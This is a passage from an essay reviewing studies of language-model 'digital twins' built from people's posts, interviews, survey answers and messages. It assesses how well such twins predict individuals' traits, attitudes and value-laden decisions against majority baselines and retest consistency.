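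The model Gemma estimated openness to new ideas and experiences no more accurately with the posts than without them. Its average error was 0.49 points with the posts and 0.47 without. Both errors were smaller than the 0.68 from drawing a score at random from the known distribution in a large population, so doing better than a random draw doesn't show that Gemma learned anything from the posts. For neuroticism, the tendency to worry and be easily upset, its error was 0.65 with the posts and 0.63 without, when it answered the whole questionnaire at once.

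The random draw is also easy to beat. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a random draw misses by about 1.13σ on average, while predicting the population average for everyone misses by only about 0.80σ. A model can therefore cut the error by 29% without distinguishing between people. For this reason, Di Cursi and colleagues also include the population average as a comparison.

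The posts did help in some cases. GPT-4's error for openness fell from 0.58 to 0.50 when it read them, and its error for agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness, fell from 0.69 to 0.60. The improvement for openness looks different once people are separated by their real scores:

| Users' real openness | GPT-4's average error after reading their posts |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | about 1.1 |
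| Middle half | about 0.4 |
| Highest quarter | about 0.2 |

Most people in the sample were very open, with a median score of 4.25 out of 5. A model that rated nearly everyone as open would make errors much like these. It would be badly wrong about the conventional minority, for whom GPT-4 did worse than the random draw. Di Cursi and colleagues found that the models tended to do best with typical people across traits. The clearest exception was GPT-4 on agreeableness, where the posts also helped it with some of the least agreeable users.

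This matters more for a value baseline than the average error does. If software analyzes an unusually ruthless woman's letters and rates her as fairly kind, an examiner may accept a fairly kind emulation of her.

Giving the models more text did not reliably help. As Di Cursi and colleagues increased the amount, the errors of the three smaller models fluctuated, while GPT-4's stayed about the same. Gemma stopped giving usable answers at around 3,500 words. Extra detail can also fail to help when researchers write the descriptions themselves. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that adding detail to invented characters made a model's internal representations of them more alike.

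The result shows that error does not necessarily fall as the amount of text grows. It does not show that long archives are useless, because GPT-4 is more than three years old, the other three models are small, and current models handle long texts far better. The texts were also very short for this subject. Kiriluk's archive, for example, ran to about 4,000 pages.

GPT-4 had trouble at least partly because it often could not infer a person's traits from their posts. When Di Cursi and colleagues gave it the person's real trait scores instead, it filled in the questionnaire fairly consistently with them, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. Stouffer's judges did well with texts of about the same length, but they were looking for only one attitude, and the writers had spent all 1,000 words on it. A Facebook user's 900 words may be about football and birthdays and give no evidence of whether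 the user keeps promises.

Personality traits are different from values. Two equally agreeable people can disagree about whether loyalty to a friend excuses a lie. No result here shows how well a current model could infer such priorities from a person's own writing.

### When the writing and the questionnaire disagree

Suppose a woman rates tradition as unimportant on a questionnaire, but her diary mentions church every week. One of the two may be wrong: she may have answered as the freethinker she would like to be, or a program may have counted the word "church" as a sign of tradition when she only drives her mother there. Both could also be right, since she rated what she endorses and wrote about how she spends her Sundays.

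Random error alone is unlikely to explain the large gap Boyd and colleagues found. If a theme and a survey value measured exactly the same thing, their correlation would equal the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the survey's reliability is 0.7, error could reduce a perfect correlation to 0.2 only if the theme's reliability were 0.2² ÷ 0.7, or about 0.06. The essay scores would then be almost pure noise. Six minutes of writing is a small sample, but it is unlikely to produce scores that unreliable.

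This calculation covers only random errors. Stouffer points out that a student who faked the attitude test consistently would get the same false score on both forms, and the test would look reliable. A clumsy or dishonest life history could also mislead all the judges in the same direction. He also lists innocent reasons why the test and the life history might disagree. Attitudes can shift between the two sittings, and writing the life history may itself shift them. People may imagine a different audience for each, and one format may draw out lasting convictions while the other draws out passing opinions.

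The argument that two measures disagree because they measure different things is strongest where people answer different questions. An essay about one's values shows what comes to mind first, while a rating shows how important something seems once somebody else has mentioned it. A man may never write about his health until he is ill, and still rate it above everything else. Stouffer's two measures agreed much better than those of Boyd and colleagues, but they also had a much more similar target, one attitude to one set of laws. The argument that the disagreement comes from error is stronger where both methods are meant to estimate the same score, as when a model fills in a questionnaire on someone's behalf and gets unusual people wrong.

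### What conduct could settle

To decide between these readings, researchers would need to know what the same people did from a source other than the people themselves, such as bank records, sound recordings or the accounts of those affected. They could then test whether the writing predicts conduct after controlling for the questionnaire, and whether the questionnaire predicts conduct after controlling for the writing. If only one improves the prediction, the other is probably mistaken, at least about that kind of conduct, but if both do, each contains information the other lacks.

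Suppose that scores from writing and from a questionnaire each correlate at 0.3 with how much people give away, so each alone accounts for 9% of the variation in giving. If the scores correlate with each other at 0.8, using both accounts for only 10%. If they correlate at 0.2, using both accounts for 15%. A weak match between the two scores may therefore be useful to an examiner if both are linked to conduct, but it is a bad sign if one of them is not.

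The conduct used as a check must also reflect the value being tested. A student of Stouffer's who supported prohibition and drank in private was not necessarily lying on the test. He might have thought the law was good for the country but still wanted to drink. The proper check on his attitude to the law would be his vote rather than his drinking. With broader values such as benevolence, it is much harder to say which acts count, and one convenient act, such as a donation to a stranger, cannot test all of them.

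An examiner can try this on a small scale with one living woman. One reader sees only her letters, another sees only her questionnaire, and each predicts what she did on 40 past occasions that neither source mentions. The examiner then checks the predictions against bank records and other people's accounts. If the two readers disagree about 12 occasions and the one who read the letters is right about ten of them, luck would produce a result at least that good about 2% of the time. If the letters correctly predict how she treats her family and the questionnaire correctly predicts how she votes and donates, the examiner should keep both and stop asking which one shows her real values.

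## Whether a long interview reveals how a person decides

Letters contain only what their writer happened to mention, and a questionnaire covers only what its designer thought to ask. In an interview, the interviewer chooses the topics and can return to an evasive answer, while the person describes real episodes and explains them in their own words. An interviewer could ask the woman who protected her brother and reported her employer about both decisions in one sitting. But the interviewer controls only the questions, and can't change one detail of what happened to her to see whether she would have decided differently.

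Psychologists have long used some interviews that focus mainly on a person's life story and others that focus mainly on their moral reasoning. In Dan McAdams's life-story interview, people divide their lives into chapters, as if writing a book, and describe key scenes such as a high point, a low point and a turning point. Researchers then rate the transcript for themes, such as whether bad events tend to lead to something good. In Lawrence Kohlberg's moral judgment interview, everyone responds to the same dilemmas. In the best known, they say whether a man should steal a drug that could save his dying wife. The interviewer keeps asking why, and scorers match the reasons to examples in a manual.

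A long interview can be called reliable if two scorers rate the same transcript alike, as Stouffer's judges did with life histories, or if the person gives much the same interview months later. Neither kind of reliability shows what the person will do. Kohlberg's scorers rate reasons rather than choices, so someone who would steal a drug to save a dying spouse and someone who would not can get the same score.

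### Two hours of questions and 1,052 twins

Park and colleagues' interviews were closer to a life story. To avoid tailoring the questions to their own tests, they borrowed a slightly shortened script from the American Voices Project, in which other researchers interview people across the United States about their lives. The script opens with the request "tell me the story of your life".

A language model conducted the interviews by voice. It read out 99 scripted questions and, after each answer, either generated a follow-up question or moved on, within a time limit for each scripted question. For example, someone who said they had enjoyed nature as a child in New Hampshire might be asked which trails they remembered. On average, an interview included about 82 follow-up questions, and the participant spoke about 6,500 words.

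The 1,052 participants, American adults aged 18 to 84, then took the General Social Survey, a personality questionnaire and five economic games with real money. Park and colleagues made each twin by putting the participant's whole interview transcript into a language model's prompt. Two weeks later, participants repeated everything except the interview, so the study does not show whether a second interview would have produced the same twin. Someone who tells their life story in the week after a funeral, for example, may choose different episodes than they would at another time.

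In the first version of the paper, from 2024, the twins' normalized accuracy on the survey was 0.85. They predicted participants' choices in the economic games less well, with a normalized correlation of 0.66, and their errors on the games were not significantly smaller than those of twins given only a few demographic facts about the person.

The correlation of 0.66 is also less impressive than it sounds, because Park and colleagues calculated it across the five games for each person and then averaged over people. A twin can score well on this measure just by giving more money in the games where most people give more.

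### What the revisions changed

In their 2026 revision, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, Park and colleagues address the objection that the interview had already asked some of the survey's questions. They compared every survey question with every interview question and removed 27 near-duplicate survey questions, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay. On the remaining 150 questions, the interview twins had a normalized accuracy of 0.83. Twins given the participant's other survey answers instead of the interview reached 0.82, twins given both reached 0.86, and twins given only demographic facts reached 0.74.

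In 2024, the interview twins did better than the survey twins, which suggested that people's own words contain information about their attitudes that multiple-choice answers do not. The revised figures do not support that claim, because the difference between 0.83 and 0.82 is not statistically significant.

How well a survey predicts a person's answers depends on whether it includes questions on related topics. When the survey twins predicted an attitude, Park and colleagues removed only the question being predicted. A twin predicting someone's view of sex before marriage still had that person's answer about sex between young teenagers. For the personality questionnaire, they removed every question about the trait being predicted, and the interview twins did much better than the survey twins, with a normalized correlation of 0.80 against 0.65. An interview may therefore be most useful for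 topics that a questionnaire leaves out.

In a further revision in November 2026, they replaced GPT-4o, the model behind the earlier twins, with the much newer Claude Opus 5.5. They also reported the majority baseline, which makes it possible to calculate how far each twin gets from that baseline toward people's own consistency:

| What the prediction used | Correct survey answers | Share of the distance covered |
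|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Participant's short self-description | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Participant's own answers at the other sitting | 79.5% | 100% |

The model clearly learned something about individuals from the interview. But its normalized accuracy of 0.87 (69.4 ÷ 79.5) makes the twins seem more like the people than they were, because they closed only half the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's consistency with their own answers. The demographic twins, with a normalized accuracy of 0.76, hardly improved on guessing the most common answer.

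Participants gave the answers used for these scores in the same sitting as the survey answers in the twins' prompts. When Park and colleagues instead scored the twins against answers from two weeks later, the interview twins led the survey twins by 0.85 percentage points. The survey twins may have had a slight advantage at first because a person's mood that day affected both the answers in the prompt and the answers to be predicted.

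Most of each interview was unnecessary for predicting attitudes. In the earlier revision, Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of every transcript, and normalized accuracy fell only from 0.83 to 0.79. When a bullet-point summary replaced the transcript, accuracy was 0.81. They report that the person had sometimes stated the answer while talking about something else. In other cases the model inferred it, for example by reasoning that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work, and a few facts about someone's life can support many such inferences.

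The games remained an exception in the November revision. No twin predicted a participant's choices in them better than the sample's average choice did, whether the twin had the interview, the survey answers or both.

### Twenty-five dilemmas

*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested whether an interview helps to predict decisions in which values conflict. A language model interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour each. It asked one open question on each of ten subjects, including fears, relationships and value conflicts. It then asked three to five follow-up questions about anything unclear, inconsistent or especially revealing, and wrote a summary of the person.

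Afterward, the participants answered 25 questions about everyday dilemmas, such as how to respond to a friend who keeps canceling plans. Most questions had three or four options, all defensible. GPT-5 then predicted each person's answers. Random guessing would have scored about 0.25.

GPT-5's accuracy was 0.400 with the full interview, 0.395 with only the ten main answers, 0.388 with the summary and 0.392 with no information about the person. Predicting the most common answer among the other participants was slightly more accurate, at 0.407. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit of the full interview over no information runs from −2.4 to +4.1 percentage points. A second model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, did no better with the interview than without it.

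### What the transcripts lacked

GPT-5 may have made errors because the interviews lacked the necessary information or because it failed to use that information. To find out which, Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the transcripts twice, using the 17 questions in which participants picked one option.

In the first audit, Claude received the transcript, the person's real answer, and GPT-5's wrong prediction with the reasoning behind it. For each of 453 errors, it looked for a passage that would lead a careful reader to favor one option over the others. It found none in 85% of cases. GPT-5 had overlooked a relevant passage in 3.8% of the errors, failed to combine several passages in 4.4%, and drawn the wrong conclusion from the right passage in 6.8%. A second auditing model, from OpenAI, found no distinguishing evidence in 90.5% of cases.

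In 60% of the cases counted in the 85%, Claude noted a related passage, usually about a general disposition that did not settle the dilemma. For example, a person might have said that they value their friends, which does not show when they would give up on one. The audit's rules also excluded any passage that supported the wrong answer as strongly as the right one, so in some of the 85% the interview contained relevant material but was misleading. These include a few cases in which people chose against values they had stated. A longer interview of the same kind might not have corrected the misleading cases.

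Knowing the outcome probably affected the first audit as well. Claude found distinguishing evidence for 63% of a sample of correct predictions but for only 15% of the wrong ones. In the second audit, Su and colleagues hid the real answers and the predictions, so Claude read only the transcript and the question for each of the 782 participant-question pairs. It found relevant evidence in 52% of the pairs, but found an explicit statement about the kind of situation in the question in only nine pairs.

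Where Claude found evidence, the option it pointed to was the person's real choice 35% of the time, while the most common answer was right 48% of the time. GPT-5 was hardly more accurate where Claude found evidence (43.1%) than where it did not (41.0%). These results make it unlikely that GPT-5 simply read informative transcripts poorly. No person checked the auditors' labels, but the second auditing model reached similar conclusions on both audits.

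In the few errors that came from bad reasoning, GPT-5 tended to predict that people would follow rules, keep the peace and honor every obligation. For example, it predicted that someone would talk things over with a friend who kept canceling, when the person had sometimes chosen to withdraw or set a limit. An examiner who used such a twin to fill gaps in a baseline of someone's values might record that person as more dutiful and forgiving than they were.

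The interviews were more informative about personality type. Participants reported their type on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into 16 types, and could name two if they were unsure. GPT-5 guessed two types for each person. At least one guess matched a reported type for 33% of people when GPT-5 read only the ten main answers, and for 54% when it also read the follow-ups. Random guesses would match for 12.5% to 24%, depending on how many types people named.

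Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews elicit traits and not decision policies. Their evidence is weaker for the claim about traits. The sample was too small to estimate the gain in matching types precisely, and the follow-ups hardly helped GPT-5 judge whether people were high or low on the five broad traits. It was right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

Other researchers have had more success with traits. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview*, used psychologists' methods for developing personality questionnaires to design an interview. They report that the interview made the variation among simulated personalities more realistic and helped predict behavior related to personality.

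### Dilemmas that nobody answered twice

Su and colleagues did not have the participants answer the dilemmas again later, so we cannot calculate a normalized accuracy or tell how much an interview could have revealed.

If people would have repeated 80% of their answers, the twin's normalized accuracy would be 0.400 ÷ 0.80, or 0.50. People's own consistency would be about 40 percentage points above the majority baseline, and the interview would have missed nearly everything stable about how they decide. If they would have repeated only 45%, the same twin's normalized accuracy would be 0.89, and there would have been hardly anything for the interview to find. The twin fails to beat the majority baseline in both cases, because dividing both scores by the same number does not change their order.

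Five pairs of questions come closest to a retest, with each pair presenting one trade-off in two different forms. In one pair, participants chose in two settings whether to share something equally, divide it by contribution or keep it. Participants took the same stance on both questions in a pair only 32.6% of the time, compared with about 29% expected from random answers.

This difference is worryingly small. Many participants may have had no settled policy on these trade-offs, or the change of setting may have given them good reasons to choose differently. A retest with identical questions would have distinguished between these explanations. The distinction matters for checking an emulation, because an examiner cannot fault the emulation for departing from a policy the original person never had.

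### Whether follow-up questions help

Su and colleagues found no clear advantage in adapting an interviewer's follow-up questions to each person. In their study, 26 participants also answered four follow-up questions that were the same for everyone. GPT-5's accuracy was 0.402 with the adaptive follow-ups and 0.394 with the fixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These participants answered the fixed questions after the dilemmas, so having just made those choices may have affected what they wrote.

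A larger comparison avoids this problem but concerns a much less personal subject. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked American homeowners about replacing windows and doors. They registered their analysis plan in advance and assigned participants at random. A language model interviewed 139 participants and followed up on their answers, while 154 recorded spoken answers to fixed questions on the same topics.

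People in the adaptive interviews said more, averaging 952 words against 609 in the fixed ones, and covered more of the planned themes. But their twins were no better at predicting how they would rate advertisements that the interviews had not mentioned. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.743 after adaptive interviews and 0.742 after fixed ones. Twins given only demographic facts scored 0.731 and 0.726 in the two groups, so interviews of either kind added little.

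Deng and colleagues think interviews may draw out considered accounts of past decisions, while people react to an advertisement quickly and by feel. They had a language model rate explanations from people and twins, and it rated the twins' explanations as distinctly more analytical. People could also make some moral choices quickly and by feel. A man who snaps at his son or hands his coat to a stranger may not have weighed anything beforehand, and may have thought of the reasons he gives an interviewer only afterward.

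Deng and colleagues also make two criticisms of Park and colleagues' study. It had no comparison group with fixed questions, so it cannot show that the follow-ups contributed anything. The interview also covered many of the same areas of life as the survey, including politics, values and family. Removing the 27 near-duplicates deals with repeated questions but leaves this broader overlap. The overlap is acceptable for an examiner, because a value baseline ought to cover what someone will later test, but it means that the twins' accuracy may not carry over to subjects the interview never touched.

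### Why attitudes were easier than dilemmas

The interview twins in the November revision beat the majority baseline by ten percentage points, while the twins in the dilemma experiment did not beat it. The choice of baseline cannot explain this difference, since both groups of researchers compared their twins with the most common answer. Sample size cannot explain it either. Forty-six people are too few to detect a gain of two points, but the confidence interval excludes a gain anywhere near ten. Interview length is also an unlikely explanation, because the interview twins kept most of their accuracy with only a fifth of the transcript.

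The participants may account for part of the difference. Park and colleagues recruited adults of all ages and political views. People who differ that much are easier to tell apart, as with the students who held extreme opinions on prohibition. In the dilemma experiment, 41 of the 46 participants were 30 or younger.

The kind of question probably matters more. Attitudes to public issues tend to correlate with party, religion and upbringing, all of which come up when people tell their life stories. A dilemma makes a person choose between two things they care about. Knowing that a woman values both honesty and her friends is not enough for the model to predict whether she would write a glowing reference for a friend who doesn't deserve it.

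The economic games support this explanation, because they also require a trade-off between keeping money and sharing it or trusting someone with it, and the two-hour interviews failed there too. The two projects therefore agree fairly well about decisions, and the high scores come from attitudes and traits. However, without a retest, it remains possible that the dilemma answers were simply less stable than the survey answers.

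### Asking about decisions

If people describe their character without revealing how they decide, an interviewer could ask about decisions instead. The four fixed follow-up questions in the dilemma experiment already did this to some extent. They covered a time when circumstances forced the person to compromise on something they cared about, a choice between their own wishes and the needs of someone close, a principle they had once broken, and a disagreement with a friend or colleague. GPT-5 cited the answers in 59% of its predictions on the single-choice questions, but they barely changed its overall accuracy, which was 0.394 with them and 0.391 without.

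Four episodes is a small sample, and the participants chose which ones to tell. Su and colleagues recommend questions much closer to the decisions the model must predict. These questions would pose the same kind of trade-off under a stated constraint, ask what the person did rather than what they think is right, and cover all the areas of life at issue.

An interviewer could begin by asking the woman who protected her brother what else she could have done, what she expected to lose, and what nearly changed her mind. The interviewer would then ask about a time when she put honesty before loyalty to someone close to her. Her report on her employer may not count, since she may never have felt any loyalty to him. Finally, the interviewer would change one detail at a time, asking whether she would have reported her brother if he had hurt someone, or if a colleague had been about to take the blame.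 These last answers are about imagined cases, but they show where she thinks the limit lies, which her two real decisions do not.

The evidence that questions this close to the target would help is modest so far. When Deng and colleagues gave a twin a person's responses to one advertisement, its score for predicting that person's ratings of a similar advertisement rose from 0.743 to 0.787. This gain may only reflect how freely the person gives high ratings. In another task, people ranked three marketing claims, which forces a trade-off. Agreement between the predicted and real rankings was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. Adding the person's other ranking to the twin's input raised agreement only from 0.348 to 0.370, a change that could be due to chance. Agreement reached 0.611 when the input also included the person's explanation of the same ranking the twin had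 to predict.

This suggests that an examiner who wants a value baseline should ask directly about the conflicts they intend to test, and should not expect the answers to reveal much about other conflicts. An experiment could check this by interviewing people about some of their decisions and predicting others that the interviewer never raised. It would need about 184 people to halve the width of the dilemma experiment's confidence interval, and each person should answer the dilemmas twice.

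## Whether a language-model twin predicts the individual or the average person

Most people could give a twin much more than an hour or two of interview, such as years of messages or answers to hundreds of survey questions. The extra material might let the model predict where a person differs from everyone else, which is what a value baseline needs. Or it might only add personal detail to answers the model would have given for almost anybody of the same age, education and politics.

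### Three ways to use a person's data

The simplest way to build a twin is to put all the data into the prompt, as Park and colleagues did with their interviews, so that the model has every word available when it answers. But a prompt can hold only so much, and the model may give a crucial sentence no more weight than a trivial one. Builders often shorten the data by having a model summarize it, which loses detail. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives an example from a German survey. One statement was that the person gets annoyed when others take attention away from them, and a woman chose the lowest of six ratings for how well it described her. The model summarized this only as her not getting annoyed, which would also fit someone who chose the second-lowest rating.

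Retrieval, which Turchin used for his diaries, adds to the prompt only the passages that a search finds for each question. This works for archives of any size and lets the model answer from what the person wrote, but the model doesn't get any passage the search misses. For example, the best evidence of whether a woman would forgive a business partner who lied to her may be a letter in which she forgave her sister for selling their mother's house. A search for passages about business and lying could easily miss that letter.

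Further training, or fine-tuning, adjusts the model's weights to better predict the person's text. The model can pick up habits that nobody would think to describe, such as how quickly the person turns a quarrel into a joke. But training mainly reinforces frequent patterns, so an event the person mentioned once may have little effect on the model, and nobody can look up or correct individual facts in the weights. Training on one person's writing can also damage the model. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that adjusting all the weights on a volunteer's messages made performance much worse, so they trained only a small set of added weights.

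### Passing as someone and choosing as they would

In 2022, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on Daniel Dennett's works, in the experiment that Turchin and Sitelew cite. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Experts on Dennett's work tried to pick out his answer from the five. The experts were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing and the 80% that the researchers had expected. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. Dennett thought that most of the model's answers were pretty good and a few were nonsense, and he would have endorsed some of the best.

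The experiment showed early on that a language model, the now-obsolete GPT-3, could imitate a writer well enough to mislead people who knew his work. The conditions were favorable because Dennett had published arguments on many of the subjects he was asked about. His books would have helped much less in predicting whether he would lend money to an unreliable friend.

Guo and colleagues ran a similar test on private life, using about 73,000 messages that one volunteer had accumulated over roughly ten years. They built five twins from a small language model, using fine-tuning, two kinds of retrieval, and combinations of fine-tuning and retrieval. The volunteer and the twins answered 60 questions, half of them everyday chat and half about opinions and preferences. Seven friends, who had each known the volunteer for at least three years, ranked the six replies to each question by how likely they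 were to be the volunteer's. Five strangers did the same with only a basic profile of the volunteer.

The strangers ranked some of the twins as high as the volunteer or higher, but the friends put the volunteer's real reply first more often than any twin's. Fine-tuning helped most with the style of everyday chat, and retrieval helped most with opinions. The friends liked twins that combined methods best, preferring fine-tuning plus retrieval to fine-tuning alone in 61% of comparisons and to retrieval alone in 69%.

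A twin can score well on this test by sounding like the volunteer, even if it doesn't make the same choice. Asked whether they were more drawn to the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of small ones, the volunteer chose big cities. The fine-tuned twin replied that both had their appeal and asked the question back. On average, the judges ranked this evasion slightly above another twin's reply, which leaned toward big cities but also mentioned enjoying the quiet of a small town.

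Conversely, a twin that made every choice correctly but explained itself in stiff, formal prose would still be useful, even though the friends would spot it immediately. An examiner interested in values should therefore compare the twin's choices with the person's and ignore its writing style.

Guo and colleagues also varied how many years of messages the best twin could use. The similarity between its wording and the volunteer's increased as they added older messages, up to about eight years, then leveled off and declined slightly. They suggest that very old messages may reflect outdated habits, but a measure of shared wording cannot show whether outdated values were also a problem.

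### Five hundred answers and 88 new questions

Testing how well twins predict choices requires many people who have answered the same questions. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected and published such a dataset in *Twin-2K-500*. Their 2,058 American participants spent about two and a half hours in total on four surveys. The first three contained 500 questions, which covered 19 personality tests, tests of reasoning and knowledge, and economic games. Toubia and colleagues held back 88 of the questions, from 17 tasks, and gave each participant's twin that person's answers to the rest. The fourth survey repeated the 88 questions to measure how consistently participants answered them.

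The twins scored 71.7% on the held-out questions, compared with 81.7% for people's retest consistency and 59.2% for random answers. Dividing the twins' score by people's consistency gives a normalized accuracy of 0.88, but the twins' improvement over random answers was only 56% of the gap between random answers and people's consistency. Random answers are also a weaker baseline than the average answer to each question, which beat a language model in Ahn and colleagues' reanalysis.

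How the twin was built made little difference. Accuracy was 68.0% when a summary replaced the full answers, and 69.6% after fine-tuning on 500 examples. Newer models did not do much better. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* reports accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0% for six models on the same data. For about half the tasks, the models' correlations across people were no higher than random answers might produce.

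The held-out questions are mostly about errors of reasoning and whether to buy 40 products at given prices. The question closest to a moral choice is about a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of the people who take it. Some people refuse the vaccine because they would rather risk a death from the flu than cause one by acting. About 45% of the participants refused, but only 4% of the twins did. Even if every twin that refused belonged to a person who refused, the twins would have matched the answers of only about 59% of participants. Five other models refused 0.2% to 9.4% of the time.

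An examiner might hope to use a twin to fill in answers that the person never gave. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks show how well twins predict answers researchers already have, but not how many questions researchers could safely stop asking people.

### Nineteen studies and five distortions

The held-out questions in Twin-2K-500 came from well-known experiments, which language models may have read about during training. Peng and colleagues therefore invited the same participants back for 19 new studies, on subjects such as politics, privacy, fairness and hiring by algorithm. Altogether 1,784 people took part. Peng and colleagues registered 164 outcomes in advance and compared each person's answer with the twin's, varying how much the model knew about the person:

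| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins given hundreds of answers about personality, thinking and money came no measurably closer to people's answers than twins given 14 demographic facts, since the difference between 0.746 and 0.748 is not statistically significant. The extra answers did help the twins rank people more accurately, but the correlation was still only 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variance between people.

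Peng and colleagues describe five ways the twins distorted human behavior. One, which they call insufficient individuation, is that the twins differed too little from one another. The twins' answers varied less than people's answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer differed by 25.2% of the scale from the person's answer, but by only 17.5% from the answer of a model given no information about the person.

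Stereotyping is a related distortion. The twins' answers were closest, at 0.132, to those of models given only the demographic facts. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports a similar result from the same dataset, where a few facts from a profile predicted the twin's answers better than they predicted the person's. The twins of two women of the same age, party and income are likely to agree about whether to report a cousin for tax fraud, even if the women disagree.

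The twins also represented some groups better than others, which Peng and colleagues call representation bias. They were more accurate for people with more education and income, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Other errors leaned in a consistent ideological direction. The twins' answers showed more trust in people than the participants' answers did, more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and less objection to algorithms that select job applicants. Finally, the twins were hyper-rational, in that their answers showed knowledge the participants lacked and avoided common errors of judgment.

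All five distortions would be a problem in a value baseline. A twin of a very conservative woman who left school at 16 and goes to church every day would probably be less accurate than a twin of her moderate, college-educated neighbor. Its errors would also tend to make her look more typical and more trusting than she is. On moral subjects, correlations were higher than average for questions about helping others and about conflict but lower for questions where one answer would make a person look good, and many questions about values belong to both groups.

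Better models might reduce these distortions. Peng and colleagues tried several, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation with any model or setting was 0.232. Models have improved a great deal since then, but with Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues' interview twins still closed only half the gap between the majority baseline and people's own consistency.

### Better use of the same answers

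A model that has 500 answers but behaves as though it had 14 may be failing to pick out the relevant ones. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) had a language model rewrite each person's answers as a three-part profile. The background part covers who the person is and what they believe, and the decision part covers how they reason. The evaluation part covers what they value, including their attitude to risk, generosity in games and the prices they would pay.

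In a test on 100 people from Twin-2K-500, two small models were 1.27 and 1.19 percentage points more accurate with the profile than with the original answers. Most of the gain came from the evaluation part, and the gain was concentrated in the shopping questions, which made up a third of the items. When Ye and colleagues weighted all 17 tasks equally, only one of the two overall gains remained significant. For the decision part, the model was instructed to record any conflict between what people said about themselves and how they played the games. An examiner would want to know about such conflicts, but adding the decision part brought no significant overall gain in accuracy.

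*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, by Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), reports a larger improvement on the shopping questions alone. Their software proposed traits that might affect purchases and checked whether information about each trait improved predictions for 20 people and 20 products. It kept two traits, restraint in spending and a dislike of common brands, and measured them with only seven of each person's survey answers. It also produced a rule for when each trait should matter.

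The researchers then kept the rule unchanged and tested it on 30 other people and 20 other products. Accuracy was 57.3% with the full set of answers and 62.3% with the two traits. It rose from 55.8% to 62.6% when the predictions were compared with the answers the same people gave at a second sitting. People gave the same answer at both sittings 85% of the time, so using the two traits closed about a fifth of the gap between the model's accuracy and people's own consistency. Three other models were given all the answers, and none did significantly better than the first model did with the two traits.

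Relevance also mattered more than quantity for personality. In *Psychometric Comparability*, twins given only the answers most closely related to the five broad traits predicted people's personality responses nearly as well as twins given everything. This supports Branwen's argument that well-chosen questions are more useful than a large passive record. But someone has to find out which answers are relevant. Deng, Ye and Candogan did so by checking predictions against 20 people's real answers about 20 products. To find out which answers are relevant to conflicts between honesty and loyalty, researchers would need many people's decisions in such conflicts.

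### Twins from household panels

Adding data improved predictions much more in Kinzinger and Hartmann's experiment. They took 949 answers per person from the 2023 round of the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed the same households regularly since 1984. They gave three models up to 766 of these answers for each of 500 people and had the models predict the other 183. As they added data, the average correlation across people rose by about 0.22, and the best twins reached 0.590, three times the figure in Peng and colleagues' studies. The highest accuracy was 78.8%.

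The improvement was largest on the hardest questions. For one of the models, Kinzinger and Hartmann sorted the questions by how accurately it answered them without any information about the person. Giving the model all the data instead of just demographic facts raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on the hardest third of the questions and by 2.2 on the easiest third. Easy questions are mainly those on which most people give the same answer, so the extra data helped to predict when a person's answer would differ from the common one.

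Kinzinger and Hartmann also compared presenting the data as a written summary of the person with presenting it as the original list of questions and answers. With all the data available, the list gave higher accuracy for every model, by between 0.3 and 9.8 percentage points, but correlations hardly changed. The list also consists of things people told an interviewer, so this comparison does not show that conduct is more informative than self-description.

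The subject matter of the questions probably also contributes to the high correlation. Only about seven of the 183 held-out questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. The largest group, 22%, concerned migration and integration, followed by housing and employment. Someone's job and address history can reveal a lot about their pension or heating, but much less about whether they would lie for a friend. The panel also includes both many recent refugees and lifelong residents, two groups that are easy to tell apart.

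In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the insurer AXA, tested twins of people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain on questions about retirement and money. Twins that received only demographic facts gave opinions that drifted toward the average. On factual questions, they gave too many correct answers and said "don't know" too rarely. Twins that received about 175 of the person's survey answers varied more realistically, but still gave too few extreme answers.

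### Chats, likes and purchases

Naturalistic records might show a person's individuality better than surveys do, because they aren't limited to a fixed list of answers. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's choices become more ordinary when agents choose on their behalf.

In one study, GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two Facebook pages that a user followed. It favored the more popular pages, though less strongly when it had a summary of the user's posts and a list of other pages they liked. Neither choice could be wrong because the user followed both pages, so the study measured only the model's bias toward popular pages.

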